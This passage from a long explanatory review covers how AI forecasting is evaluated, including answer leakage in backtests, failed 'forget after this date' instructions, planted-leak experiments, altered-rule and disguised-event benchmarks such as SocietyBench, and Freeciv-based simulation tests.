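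El Lahib and colleagues then had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, forecast 93 questions that opened after its cutoff. Its average Brier score, a measure of forecast error, was 0.244 with no pages and 0.242 with pages free of later information. Giving it only the pages that contained strong hints or answers cut the score by more than half, to 0.108. Leaks would probably distort an ordinary backtest less, because the researchers chose questions with at least one page that gave the answer and removed the clean pages, about 70 per question, that would normally appear alongside the leaky ones.

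Old pages can also leak answers if the search engine ranks them using later information. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with a date limit of 2020 and got prominent results about American politics, although the date had no strong political meaning until the events of January 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 returned the city's Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only with the pandemic. These examples suggest but don't prove that later events affected the rankings, since nobody can rerun the search engines of those years. If they did, removing updated pages won't help, because the pages returned are themselves old. The tester would need an older or much simpler search engine, which would find less.

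### Cutoffs that are not firm

Without a search tool, a model can still draw answers from its training data, and its stated cutoff is an unreliable guide to what that data contains. In August 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023 and denied having information about anything later. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in San Francisco on 15 November. This doesn't prove that its training data went past October, because newspapers had discussed a possible visit that month and the model could have guessed the date.

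Facts from after the stated cutoff can reach a model in ordinary ways. The cutoff may cover only the main body of training text, and people's ratings of the model's answers, which the developer continues to collect, can contain a little later information. Companies also give their chatbots standing instructions that can mention later events. Those for Anthropic's Claude reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. Testers can exclude events from the first few months after the stated cutoff, but this shortens an already short test period.

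### Telling a model to forget

A tester who runs out of clean questions might tell the model to ignore what it learned after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this on nine models in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*. They used 201 Metaculus questions that resolved before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, so every model could have read the answers, and 276 that resolved after the latest cutoff, so none could have. The instruction was to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, a date before any of the outcomes.

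If the instruction had worked, the models would have done about equally well on both sets. Without it, they did much better on the older questions, and adding it closed only 48% of the gap. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because the results of elections and wars appear so often in training data. The newer questions were not much harder in themselves. Metaculus users' early forecasts had a Brier score of 0.243 on them and 0.232 on the older ones.

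Asking the models to reason step by step made little further difference to the scores, although the resulting reasoning appeared not to use leaked answers. Li and colleagues had another model check it for references to events after the permitted date, and about 99% of it passed. Reasoning from models specially trained to reason passed slightly more often, but these models kept a larger advantage on the older questions than the others did, 0.097 in Brier score against 0.067. For example, when asked about the chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by the start of 2024, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that such ceasefires are rare, suggested 10–20% as a starting point, and then answered 4%. There was no ceasefire. Readers can't tell from the text whether the lower estimate came from memory or from a sensible adjustment for that particular war.

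Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions, which resolved in the last three months of 2024. That was after GPT-5.1's cutoff in September 2024 but mostly before DeepSeek-V3.2's, around the end of the year. GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 and DeepSeek 0.136 (lower is better). Question difficulty can't explain the difference, since both models answered the same questions. Nor can DeepSeek being a better forecaster overall, since it did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 on questions that resolved after both cutoffs (0.23 against 0.21).

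This is good evidence that the instruction failed, but weaker evidence that DeepSeek remembered the answers, because its training data also included ordinary news from that autumn. It may have known how a negotiation stood in November without knowing how it ended in December. The instruction ruled out both kinds of knowledge, but only knowing the outcome would be cheating in a backtest set in late November.

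### Why scores cannot separate skill, recency and leakage

A common check for contamination compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. If the model does better on the earlier questions, testers suspect leakage. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, ran a version of this check on questions whose answers could not have leaked. They scored five leading models on ForecastBench questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, and split each set of questions into an earlier and a later half. Four of the five did noticeably better on the earlier half, by as much as 0.061 in Brier score, so the check would have wrongly flagged all four for leakage.

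The explanation is recency, since the models' legitimate knowledge was more up to date for the earlier half. When Zhang and Stadie compared the models over a common period, the gaps shrank together.

They also prove that no amount of backtest data can solve the problem alone. Let m be the model's average error on questions of a given difficulty x that resolve at a given distance g from the cutoff, with g negative before the cutoff. Let m₀ be the error the model would have made using only legitimate knowledge, and L the reduction in error due to leakage. Then

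m(x, g) = m₀(x, g) − L(x, g).

For events after the cutoff, L is zero because the model can't have memorised what had not yet happened. For earlier events, the tester sees only the error m. A low m may come from skill or recency, which lower m₀, or from leakage, which raises L.

Suppose a model's average Brier score is 0.12 on questions before its cutoff and 0.20 on equally difficult ones after it. Fresher knowledge, leaked answers, or both could account for the difference of 0.08. Leakage could even have lowered the earlier score by more than 0.08, if the model would otherwise have done worse on the earlier questions than on the later ones. Logically, the effect of leakage could be anywhere from zero to 0.88, since the earlier score without leakage could be as high as 1, and adding more questions would not narrow that range. For the same reason, equal scores before and after the cutoff don't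 show that a backtest is free of leakage.

### Why a little leakage goes a long way

Leakage doesn't have to mean that the model remembers the answer. It may have absorbed a few later facts that make one outcome seem more natural. Zhang and Stadie represent this as a pull from the honest forecast towards the outcome:

P = (1 − w)·P_honest + w·Y,

where Y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and w is the strength of the leak, from 0 for none to 1 for full memorisation. The pull leaves a fraction 1 − w of the original distance between forecast and outcome. The Brier score squares that distance, so if b₀ is the honest forecast's error, the error becomes (1 − w)²·b₀. The reduction due to leakage is therefore

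b₀ − (1 − w)²·b₀ = b₀·w(2 − w).

An honest forecaster who gave a probability of 0.3 to an event that then happened would have a squared error of (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49.

| Strength of leak (w) | Forecast | Error | Share of the gain from full memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.2401 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.1225 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |

A half-strength leak moves the forecast to 0.65, which looks cautious enough not to raise suspicion. It still improves the model's score by three quarters as much as knowing the answer would.

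The formula also implies that leakage helps most where the honest forecast was most wrong. An honest forecast of 0.9 would have had an error of 0.01, and even perfect memory could not have reduced the error by more than that. Backtests are therefore least trustworthy on surprising events. If a tester asks whether a model would have foreseen a financial crisis, leakage can inflate the score far more than it could on an easy question, and an average contamination rate across many easy questions would hide this.

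The formula assumes that leaked information always pulls towards the truth. Real leaks can mislead, for example when a model has read a confident prediction that turned out wrong.

### Planting a leak to see whether the methods find it

To test the formula, Zhang and Stadie needed a case where they knew how much had leaked. They further trained two copies of an open-weight model on the same 95 million tokens (fragments of words) of text, including news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions on which the original model was uncertain. They left the outcomes in one copy's documents and removed them from the other's, so that both copies gained the same background knowledge but only the first could learn the answers. They varied the number of documents per question at random, from none to 64.

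Background knowledge mattered a good deal. On the topics covered, the copy that never saw an outcome beat the original model by 0.036 in Brier score. The copy that saw outcomes improved more, and its lead over the other copy grew from about 0.01 with one document per question to about 0.04 with 16 and 0.063 with 64. There was no significant difference on questions for which neither copy had any documents.

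With 64 documents, the gain was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth, much as the formula predicts. The prediction fell within the margin of error for only three of the five groups, and it overstated the gain on the hardest questions because the leaks moved the forecasts less there than elsewhere. These results also come from further training one fairly small model, and leading models acquire their knowledge somewhat differently.

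### Two ways to measure leakage

Scores alone are not enough, so a tester also needs information from outside the backtest, such as a reliable cutoff date. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually as events get further from the cutoff, while memorised outcomes stop at it. If a model's error jumps at that date and the questions don't suddenly get harder, the jump is evidence of leakage. This test, which economists call a regression discontinuity, measures leakage only near the cutoff. It can also miss some leakage, because news takes time to enter training data and some questions are effectively settled before they formally resolve.

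The tester can also compare the model with a clean one, whose training data can't include any of the outcomes from either side of the date. The clean model's error will also rise over time as the questions get further from its training data, and the tester uses that rise to estimate the effect of recency. Suppose the clean model's Brier score rises from 0.17 on the earlier questions to 0.22 on the later ones, while the suspect model's rises from 0.12 to 0.20. The tester attributes 0.05 of the suspect model's 0.08 rise to recency and the remaining 0.03 to leakage. Adding that 0.03 to the suspect model's score on the earlier questions gives a leakage-adjusted score of 0.15.

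Recency has to affect the two models equally, even if one is better than the other. A weak model may gain so little from recent knowledge that its score barely changes, which makes the suspect model appear to have leaked answers. When Zhang and Stadie used the old GPT-3.5 Turbo as the clean model for Alibaba's Qwen3.5, they measured an apparent leak of 0.055, but a better-matched comparison showed no significant leakage.

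The planted leak gives some idea of how far to trust such figures. At the artificial cutoff, the method based on a jump detected the leak, finding 0.052 for the copy that had seen outcomes and 0.012 for the one that had not. But it measured the leak's size poorly, since the true average benefit per question was only 0.024. Most of the planted outcomes were "no", so the leaky copy had learned to favour "no" in general, which made it do worse on later questions and made the jump bigger. Subtracting such a jump from a model's score would therefore be a mistake.

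### What the methods find in deployed models

Zhang and Stadie tested DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 for jumps at each model's cutoff, using two other models for comparison, and found no statistically significant jumps. In a separate test, they examined five models that had looked contaminated on the simple before-and-after check. None showed significant leakage after the researchers adjusted the results against GPT-5, which they had selected for its similar response to recency.

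These results don't rule out contamination. The smallest leak the second test could reliably detect was between 0.046 and 0.098, depending on the model. In the planted-leak experiment, it took 64 documents per question to produce an effect of 0.063, so substantial contamination could go unnoticed. For Qwen3.5, the researchers knew only that the cutoff fell in 2026, and they had to use a dividing date that was probably inside the training period. A leak of equal size on both sides of that date would cancel out.

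Zhang and Stadie did find one sign of leakage when they compared GPT-5.5's backtest forecasts with live forecasts from two older models in the same family. ForecastBench had archived the live forecasts before the outcomes were known, so they could not have been influenced by leaked answers. GPT-5.5's advantage over the older models fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124). The drop was 0.108 when they compared only questions with similar lead times, which departed from the original plan.

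This result calls for caution because only 60 of the questions resolved before the cutoff, against 339 after it. It also holds only if the stated cutoff is right to within about a month and nothing else changed the gap between the models at that time. Jumps of up to 0.048 appeared at dates when no model had a cutoff. In the comparison with models from other companies, GPT-5.5's jump was only 0.034, which was not significant. Zhang and Stadie describe the finding as a footprint at one date, and it provides little information about how much GPT-5.5's backtest scores are inflated overall.

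The method detects contamination that other researchers had already documented. On a set of dated programming problems, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each did about nine percentage points better just before their cutoffs than just after, relative to other models, and neither showed a significant jump at any other date tested. The lack of clear signals in most forecasting tests is therefore not simply a failure of the method, although forecasts are noisier to measure.

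### Frozen archives and replayed events

Newer backtests try to prevent leakage, for example by replacing the live web with an archive that nobody can edit. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) uses about 18 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026, and a model forecasting as of a given date can retrieve only what people had posted before it. Searching this archive improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models tested, with the largest improvement from 0.234 to 0.179, so search can help even without leaked answers. It helped when Reddit users had discussed the deciding facts in advance, and made forecasts worse when they had only speculated.

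However, the choice of questions inflates these results. Ye and colleagues kept only 216 betting markets for which the archive held strong evidence, and they judged the evidence partly by how well it supported the outcome that occurred. Events that surprised everyone on Reddit are therefore probably missing. The forecasts are also dated the day before each market closed, which is too late for most decisions.

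*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer stretch of each event. It combines 1,568 resolved events from the prediction market Polymarket with 18.8 million dated news articles. A model forecasts the same event on several past dates, seeing more of the news each time, and the tester can replay the sequence exactly for another model. Forecasts are graded with a version of the Brier score for events with several possible outcomes, which runs from 0 (best) to 2. Spreading the probability evenly would score 0.771. On 230 events from March to June 2026, access to the articles improved the scores of all 12 models tested. The best model scored 0.546, against 0.498 for the market price on the same dates. The market's score also improved more over the course of an event, from 0.597 in the first third to 0.438 in the last, while the models' average improved only from 0.670 to 0.606.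 Traders may have had information that was not in the archive, so the comparison is not quite fair to the models.

Dates remain a weak point because *Forecast-Dojo* usually takes them from information supplied by the publisher. If a publisher revised an article before the archive captured it but kept the original date, the article could contain facts from after that date. A frozen archive also can't keep outcomes out of a model's training data. Both sets of researchers relied on models older than the events, but a model released next year may have been trained on text that reveals all the outcomes. The archive will still be useful then, but it will need new questions.

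### Filters and claim-by-claim checks

In *OracleProto*, Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026) let the model search the live web but filter the results. Their system admits a question only if the model's stated cutoff comes before the date of the forecast, and it limits searches to pages from before that date. A second model then removes any search result that seems to contain later information. This second model has no access to the question or the answer, because a filter with the answer might also remove legitimate evidence for it.

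Four models answered 300 questions. On a scale where 100 means every answer was right, they scored 41 to 45 without searching, 56 to 61 with the full system, and 72 to 73 with the date limit alone. Removing the filter raised each model's score by at least 12.65 points, more than the 11.0 points between the best and worst of the 27 model configurations in the main test. A ranking that mixed scores obtained with and without the filter would therefore mean very little.

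Leakage accounts for only part of that difference. The filter threw out more than half of the search results, including legitimate ones such as published schedules of coming events. Paleka and colleagues point out that filters of this kind may also make a model look better than it is. An article updated after the event may originally have pointed to the wrong outcome, and discarding it removes misleading evidence that a forecaster at the time would have read.

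Ma and colleagues checked 10,000 search results that had passed the filter and found later facts in 1.37% of them. A model reads several results per question, so if eight pass the filter and leaks are spread evenly, about one attempt in ten will contain at least one leak. Some questions are also listed as resolving later than they actually did. For one about a race in Monaco, a report of the result had already appeared on the last day the model could search. As in *Hindcast*, the forecasts are for only one day ahead.

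Another fix is to check the model's reasoning. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, break the model's explanation into single factual claims and find out when each became public. They estimate how much each claim matters by asking the model for forecasts with different combinations of claims and averaging how far the forecast moves when that claim is added. A leaked claim that makes no difference to the forecast counts for little. Their system, TimeSPEC, discards claims that became public too late, searches again for earlier evidence, and makes the final forecast from the claims that passed.

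On questions that resolved before the models' cutoffs, it reduced the leaked share of the reasoning by 83–89% compared with date-limited search alone. For Qwen3.5, the worst of the three models, the share fell from 13.1% to 1.8%. Brier scores worsened by 0.003 to 0.015, but some of that may not be a real loss, since part of the original accuracy came from leaks. On questions that resolved after the cutoffs, where the models couldn't have remembered the answers, date-limited search still produced leaked shares of 17–19%, which confirms that these leaks came from the search results.

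The method can check only what the model writes down. Zhang and colleagues say that their final step keeps unchecked knowledge out of the forecast, but the model performing that step still has what it learned in training, even if its instructions contain only approved claims. Li and colleagues found that a model's reasoning can show no sign of leaked knowledge while its forecast still reflects it. Claim checks are therefore much better at catching leaks from search than leaks from training.

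A small live test is a good check on whether leaks inflated a backtest. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. The researchers estimated that about 1.65% of its search results leaked, although their automatic detector had missed 9 of the 25 leaks in a hand-checked sample. Dropping every forecast that the detector flagged changed the system's backtest score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161, where lower is better. They then ran the system on markets that were still open. On the 64 that closed within about ten days, it scored 0.1002 and the market price scored 0.1111. In a backtest on similar markets, it had done worse than the market, 0.1258 against 0.1106. If leaks had seriously inflated the backtest, the system should have done worse relative to the market in the live test than in the backtest. This result is reassuring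 but not decisive, because the test had only 64 outcomes and covered only events that were about to be settled.

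## Changed rules and disguised real events

A backtest leaves the past event unchanged and tries to keep the outcome from the model. A tester can also change the case itself, so that remembering the original is no longer enough. Researchers do this in two different ways and call both "counterfactual". An altered-rule task changes a rule or a background fact and requires the model to work out what follows, as when it has to add numbers in base 9 instead of base 10. The familiar answer is then wrong, so memory misleads the model. A disguised event is a real event with only the names and dates changed. The right answer is still what really happened, so a model that recognizes the event can simply remember the outcome.

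### One task, two sets of rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) took 11 tasks and changed one condition in each. They describe a task as a function that turns an input into an output under a "world", meaning the conditions people normally take for granted. Ordinary tests change only the input. If a model has learned the general procedure, it should do about as well under the changed conditions as under the usual ones, but it should do worse if it has learned habits tied to the usual conditions.

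Addition is the simplest case. In base 9 the digits run from 0 to 8, and a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten. Take 27 + 35. In the units column, 7 + 5 makes twelve, which is one nine and three left over, so the model should write 3 and carry 1. The next column is 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, so the answer is 63. A model that recites the familiar base-10 sum answers 62. We can check the result by converting to base 10, where 27 becomes 2 × 9 + 7 = 25, 35 becomes 32, and their total is 57, or 6 × 9 + 3. Some sums can't be used to tell whether a model reasoned or recited. For example, 23 + 14 is 37 in both bases, because neither column reaches nine.

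A model might also answer 62 because it misunderstood the instruction. Wu and colleagues therefore added a comprehension check, an easier question that depends on the same rule. For addition, they asked which number follows a given one. In base 9, 30 follows 28, so a model that answers 29 has not understood the rule.

The table gives some results for GPT-4, the strongest of the four models tested, when it was prompted to think step by step.

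| Task and change | Usual rule | Altered rule | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition, in base 9 | 98% | 39% | 90% |
| Working out what a program returns, with list positions counted from 1 instead of 0 | 74% | 25% | 91% |
| Judging whether chess openings are legal, with knights and bishops swapped | 88% | 54% | 100% |
| Completing a set in the card game SET, with one matching rule reversed | 100% | 61% | 96% |
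| Logical deduction, from premises that contradict common sense | 99% | 83% | 97% |

GPT-4 usually interpreted the new rule correctly but often failed to apply it. On the chess task, it always identified the pieces' positions correctly but did little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

In arithmetic, familiarity mattered more than closeness to the usual base 10. GPT-4 scored 60% in base 8 and 74% in base 16, but only 39% in base 9 and 57% in base 11, although 9 and 11 are closest to 10. Wu and colleagues attribute this to how often each base appears in text. Most scores under altered rules were still above chance, and models that did well under the usual rules tended to do well under the altered ones too, so Wu and colleagues don't conclude that the models only recited.

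### What is known about newer models

The 2023 figures describe models several generations old. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of all 11 tasks on current reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, so there is no direct measure of how much of the drop remains. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reuses the addition prompt and includes a response in which a model adds 66 and 50 in base 7. The model converts the numbers to 48 and 35 in base 10, adds them to get 83, and converts that back to the correct answer, 146. This shows a newer model applying a changed rule correctly, but one example can't establish how often it does so.

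The closest recent figures come from a test that changed facts instead of rules. Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, copied a database of football players, clubs and transfers and changed details such as countries' capitals, clubs' stadiums and players' dates of birth. They asked the models 214 questions about each version and told them to use only the tables supplied. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini did equally well on both versions when it only had to look up one value. On the altered version, it did 10.1 percentage points worse when it had to follow links between tables, and 18.9 points worse (a net loss of 14 questions out of 74) when it also had to sort, count or compare records. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a net loss of only four on the same questions, falling from 94.6% to 89.2%.

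These models are small and cheap, and the prompt did not ask for step-by-step reasoning, so the results are weak evidence about the leading systems. They do suggest a weakness to look for in newer models, which may repeat an altered fact correctly but stop using it several steps into a longer problem.

### What a drop can mean

In the football test, a model that loses track of the tables and falls back on what it knows will often be right about the real database and wrong about the altered one. Memory therefore widens the gap both by raising accuracy on the real database and by lowering it on the altered one. Wang and Liu read the models' explanations for answers that changed and found that many cited real-world facts instead of the tables, which is fairly direct evidence that memory was responsible.

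The evidence from base 9 is less clear. When Wu and colleagues put 16 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 39% to 88%. The examples either taught it the procedure or drew out one it already had. Either way, the original score understated what it could do with help, so much of the drop may reflect an unusual request more than a missing ability. But 88% is still below its 99.9% accuracy in base 10, and the finance ministry has no worked examples of token crises to give its adviser.

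Models may also do worse because the changed tasks are harder. Base 11 needs one more digit than base 10, and sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average. Wu and colleagues suspect that people would also do worse under unfamiliar rules if rushed, but would manage with enough time. They didn't test people, so their results don't show how large a drop would be normal.

An average score also doesn't show whether a model can't do a problem or just does it unreliably. Suppose two models each get 40% of base-9 sums right. One always solves the same 40% and never the rest, while the other has a 40% chance on every sum. After 32 attempts at each sum, the second model will have solved practically all of them at least once, and the first will still be at 40%. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, gave reasoning models 32 attempts at each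 of a large set of addition and multiplication problems in bases 7 and 10. Models with similar accuracy on the first attempt could differ widely in how many problems they solved at least once. A tester who wants to know whether a model lacks an ability should therefore ask each question more than once, although a person who asks for advice usually gets only one answer.

High scores can mislead too, because a model may translate an altered problem back into the familiar one. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a tester rewrites a logic puzzle about dogs to be about headphones. A model that remembers the original could swap the word back and repeat the old answer. Doing base 7 arithmetic by converting to base 10 and back is legitimate because the conversion is exact, but the ministry has no formula for converting a run on a foreign company's token into an ordinary bank run.

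Altered-rule tasks are also much simpler than most unprecedented situations. The tester states the rule for base 9 in a sentence, and the rule and the digits determine the answer. In the token crisis, nobody can list which of the usual rules about bank runs still hold, and finding that out is a large part of the adviser's job. A model could get every altered-rule task right without ever having to notice for itself that a rule had changed.

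### Altered histories and institutions

A test closer to the ministry's problem would change a country's history or institutions and then require a policy judgment. Such tests are hard to find, though a few come close.

For *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) collected 220 open questions from sources including an alternative history forum. A typical premise would be that smartphones never became widespread. Such questions have no correct answer, so the researchers grade the explanation. GPT-5.4 breaks each response into causal links and judges whether the response itself supports them. It also grades the response against criteria written for that question, such as staying faithful to the premise and covering the main mechanisms. The final score, out of 100, is the average of the two parts.

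The best of six models, GPT-5.5, scored 64.6, and the lowest scored 52.0. On the check of causal links, every model did worse on history and society than on science and technology, with GPT-5.5 scoring 57.4 compared with 72.8. Among responses that scored below 60, 14.5% of GPT-5.5's and up to 38.8% of other models' drifted away from the premise. Models in the football test similarly reverted to real-world facts partway through a longer problem.

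These scores agree fairly well with those of human graders. The correlation is 0.83, compared with 0.94 between human graders. But the check of causal links measures whether a response supports its own claims, not whether the claims are true, so a coherent account of something that would never have happened can score well. The questions also cover only what would follow from a change, not what anyone should do about it.

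In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) had five chatbot configurations rate 15 imagined reforms of American government and society twice a day for 30 days. The prompt told them to assume that all branches of government fully supported each reform, and to estimate its effect on human flourishing in the United States over 50 years. The ratings were stable, with 97% falling within one point of the median for the same reform.

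That result is less impressive than it sounds because the scale runs only from 1 to 5. If the median is 3, any rating from 2 to 4 counts as agreement. The scale has no negative values because Vasilyev, with guidance from Claude Opus 5, chose reforms that were meant to be beneficial. Vasilyev acknowledges that nobody knows the reforms' true effects, so the study can measure only consistency. Models that learned from much the same text could agree with one another and all be wrong. Consistency is still worth checking, since a ministry could hardly use an adviser whose opinion of the same reform changed within a day.

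Past policies have known effects, but those effects may have leaked into the training data. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) draws its cases from published research in economics and social science and finds that language models systematically fail when the result is counter-intuitive. The models may well have been trained on some of these studies, which makes the failures more informative, because any memory of the right answer did not outweigh what sounded plausible. An adviser with this weakness would be least useful where common sense is wrong.

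A ministry reviewing its decisions afterwards would ask another kind of what-if question: would Monday's run have happened if it had announced a guarantee on Friday? The answer depends on how frightened the token's holders already were, which the ministry can infer only from how they behaved. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) tests this kind of inference with computer programs, whose results anyone can check. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o4-mini were nearly perfect at predicting what a change to a program would do, but scored below half when they first had to work out hidden conditions from what the program had done. Those models are now old, but the distinction still matters because a test labeled "counterfactual" may not require this inference.

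### SocietyBench and its five disguised events

*SocietyBench* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) tests AI forecasts of real events that are presented under false names. The five events are a harassment dispute at a university library in Wuhan, a conflict between the United States and Iran, the American ruling that TikTok's owner must sell it or face a ban, the threat to remove the computer maker Super Micro from the Nasdaq stock exchange, and the escalation of American tariffs under Donald Trump. For each event, software gathers news reports and posts from five social media platforms and arranges them in a dated timeline that separates facts from public opinion.

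To disguise an event, software first replaces every name, using a table made for that event, and moves every date by the same number of days, up to 180 in either direction. Three language models then try to identify the event and its period. If any of them names the event, it is rejected. If they can name only the type of event, the software changes more details and they try again, for up to five rounds. A last step compares the disguised timeline with the original and repairs passages that the replacements garbled.

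Each event has 25 cutoff dates. The forecaster sees the timeline up to one of them and answers questions about what happens next. Some questions require a date, and 25,364 require a probability. Nearly half of the probability questions are about whether something will happen within increasingly long periods, from 7 to 90 days. Others cover one fact in increasing detail, pair a true outcome with false variants, or describe something that never happened. Software writes the questions and takes the answers from the rest of the timeline, and people check the material before release.

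The probability score is 100 × (1 − average distance between forecast and outcome), with more weight on questions that resolve soon. Wang and colleagues call this a calibration score, although it measures error. It is not a proper scoring rule, but the models rank the same under the Brier score. A model that answers 50% every time scores exactly 50. A separate score for predicted dates has a similar baseline, and the overall score is the average of the two.

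GPT-5.5 came first with 75.0, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash with 70.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 with 66.3. Three Chinese models scored between 63.4 and 63.7. A rule that assumes the past week's pattern will continue scored 54.2 on the probability questions, at least eight points below every model, so the models got something useful from the timelines. Nobody gave the same questions to human forecasters, so it is hard to say whether 75 is a good score.

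The large number of questions also makes the results look more certain than they are. All 25,364 come from five stories, and one unexpected turn in a story can determine the answers to hundreds of questions. GPT-5.5's probability score ranged from 66.3 on the Iran conflict to 81.7 on the tariffs. GPT-5.5 stays in first place when any one story is left out, but its lead can shrink to 2.4 points.

The errors are more useful than the ranking for judging how the models would perform as advisers. The models overestimated how likely dominant news stories were to continue in the near term. They were also better at predicting that something would not happen than that it would, with average scores of 76.1 on events that did not happen and 60.3 on events that did. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.3 and 46.4, a pattern that in an adviser would mean few false alarms but many missed events.

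### Whether the models recognised the events

A model may recognise a disguised event even when every name has been removed. Few countries have ordered the foreign owner of a very popular video app to sell it by a deadline, so a model that knows the TikTok case may recognise it from the plot. The three auditing models are meant to catch this, but SocietyBench does not report how close they came to identifying each event. Its rules also allow an event to be released when the auditors can still name its type. A model under test may also be better at recognising events than the auditors.

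Wang and colleagues also restored the real names and dates and found that the probability scores rose by only 1.0 point on average. They conclude that the models' judgments do not rely on memorised identities. The small rise could also mean that the models had already recognised the events without the real names, or that they had never learned the outcomes. A more decisive check would ask each tested model to name the event, then compare the scores of the models that could with those of the models that couldn't.

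The shifted dates prevent a model from scoring well by reciting the real ones. Wang and colleagues confirmed that answers given on the real calendar would score very badly. But every date in an event moves by the same amount, so the gaps between dates stay the same. A model that recognises the story and remembers that an extension came eleven weeks after a ruling can add eleven weeks to the shifted date of the ruling and get the extension's date exactly right.

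### What a disguise takes away

Even a perfect disguise may change more than the tester intends. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) measured how unfamiliar names and numbers affect a model's answers when it has all the information it needs. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and replaced the people, places, dates and quantities with invented ones. They used rules to keep each text consistent, so that the numbers of dead and injured in an accident still added up to the total casualties, for example. The models then answered the same questions about the real and invented versions.

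All nine models did worse on the invented versions when the questions required reasoning and the answers depended on the replaced details. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b lost 7.0 percentage points. A small model had the largest loss, 15.7 points, on questions that called for inference rather than arithmetic or dates. The models rarely gave the real-world answer by mistake, so they were not just repeating memorised answers. Familiar material seems to make the reasoning itself easier. A lower score on a disguised event is therefore weak evidence that the model had memorised the original outcome.

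In SocietyBench this loss was probably small. If the models did not recognise the events, the gain of 1.0 point from restoring the names includes the help from both memory and familiar material. But an average over five events could hide a larger loss on some questions. Someone who knows that a particular president often announces tariffs and then postpones them should use that knowledge, but the disguise prevents this unless the timeline shows the pattern. Moving the dates can also remove useful knowledge. A shift of 100 days turns a Friday into a Sunday, when courts and stock exchanges are normally closed.

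The ministry would tell a human adviser which company issued the token and where, and would expect the adviser to know how that company and its regulators had behaved before. A disguised event withholds the names, so it tests how well a model reasons from a written record alone. That is worth knowing, but a model that does badly on the test might still give good advice when told the names.

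## Simulated worlds where the effects of actions can be checked

A disguised event still has only one outcome, so it can test whether a model foresaw what followed a government's decision, but not whether the model knows what would have followed a different one. Advice depends on comparing the two. For example, if the finance ministry guarantees the token and the run stops, nobody can know whether it would have stopped without the guarantee.

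In a computer game, a tester can check the effect of a single change by saving the game and running it from that point with and without the change. FOCUS, an earlier programme run by IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, studied how history would have differed if someone had acted differently. Since nobody can rerun history, the programme had hundreds of people make predictions about complex simulations.

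Two benchmarks published in 2026 test language models in simulations based on Freeciv, an open-source strategy game modelled on the Civilization series. Computer players lead civilizations that found cities, develop technologies, trade, form alliances and fight wars over hundreds of turns.

### ForecastBench-Sim

Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) released the smaller benchmark, *ForecastBench-Sim*, in June. They ran eleven games, stopped each at turn 60 and wrote a report on its state. The report lists each civilization's cities, money, technologies and territory, and how they have changed. A model reads the report and makes forecasts for dates between turn 90 and turn 270. It might give the probability that the Komi civilization will have more than 25 cities at turn 240, or forecast the number of cities. To forecast a number, it gives five points of a probability distribution, from the 10th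 to the 90th percentile. The score for numerical forecasts extends the Brier score by adding up the squared error at every possible threshold.

The games are new, so no model can have read how they ended. The models could understand the reports, since they made almost no errors on questions about turn 60 itself, but forecasting was much harder. On the yes-or-no questions, nine models, all now superseded, had average Brier scores between 0.220 and 0.313, where lower is better. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so the weakest did worse than that. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) found that stronger models made worse long-range forecasts on the questions that asked for a number.

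To test intervention forecasts, Lee and colleagues copied a saved game, gave one civilization 500 gold or switched its government to a republic, and continued the game. They then checked whether telling a model about the change moved its forecast closer to what happened in the changed game. On average it did, for all nine models and both changes, with gains between 0.013 and 0.062. This is an easy test, since anyone told that a civilization has 500 more gold will raise their forecast of its treasury.

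A small placebo test checked whether the models were reacting only to the word "if". When Claude Opus 4.5 read a condition that changed nothing, its Brier score stayed almost the same, at 0.165 against 0.169. When the condition was a switch to a republic, the score rose to 0.360. The model was therefore reacting to the content of the condition, but a score this poor is little evidence that it reacted correctly. Lee and colleagues present these runs as demonstrations, not as a full test of intervention forecasts.

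### CivWorldBench

A much larger test followed in October. For *CIVWORLDBENCH*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated 475 worlds, each with three to ten civilizations, and picked four decision points in each, 1,900 in all. They also changed the game's code because, in the original, several of the computer players' personality traits had little effect and wars rarely ended. At each decision point, a model receives three snapshots of the world, usually 40 turns apart, and a summary of events in between.

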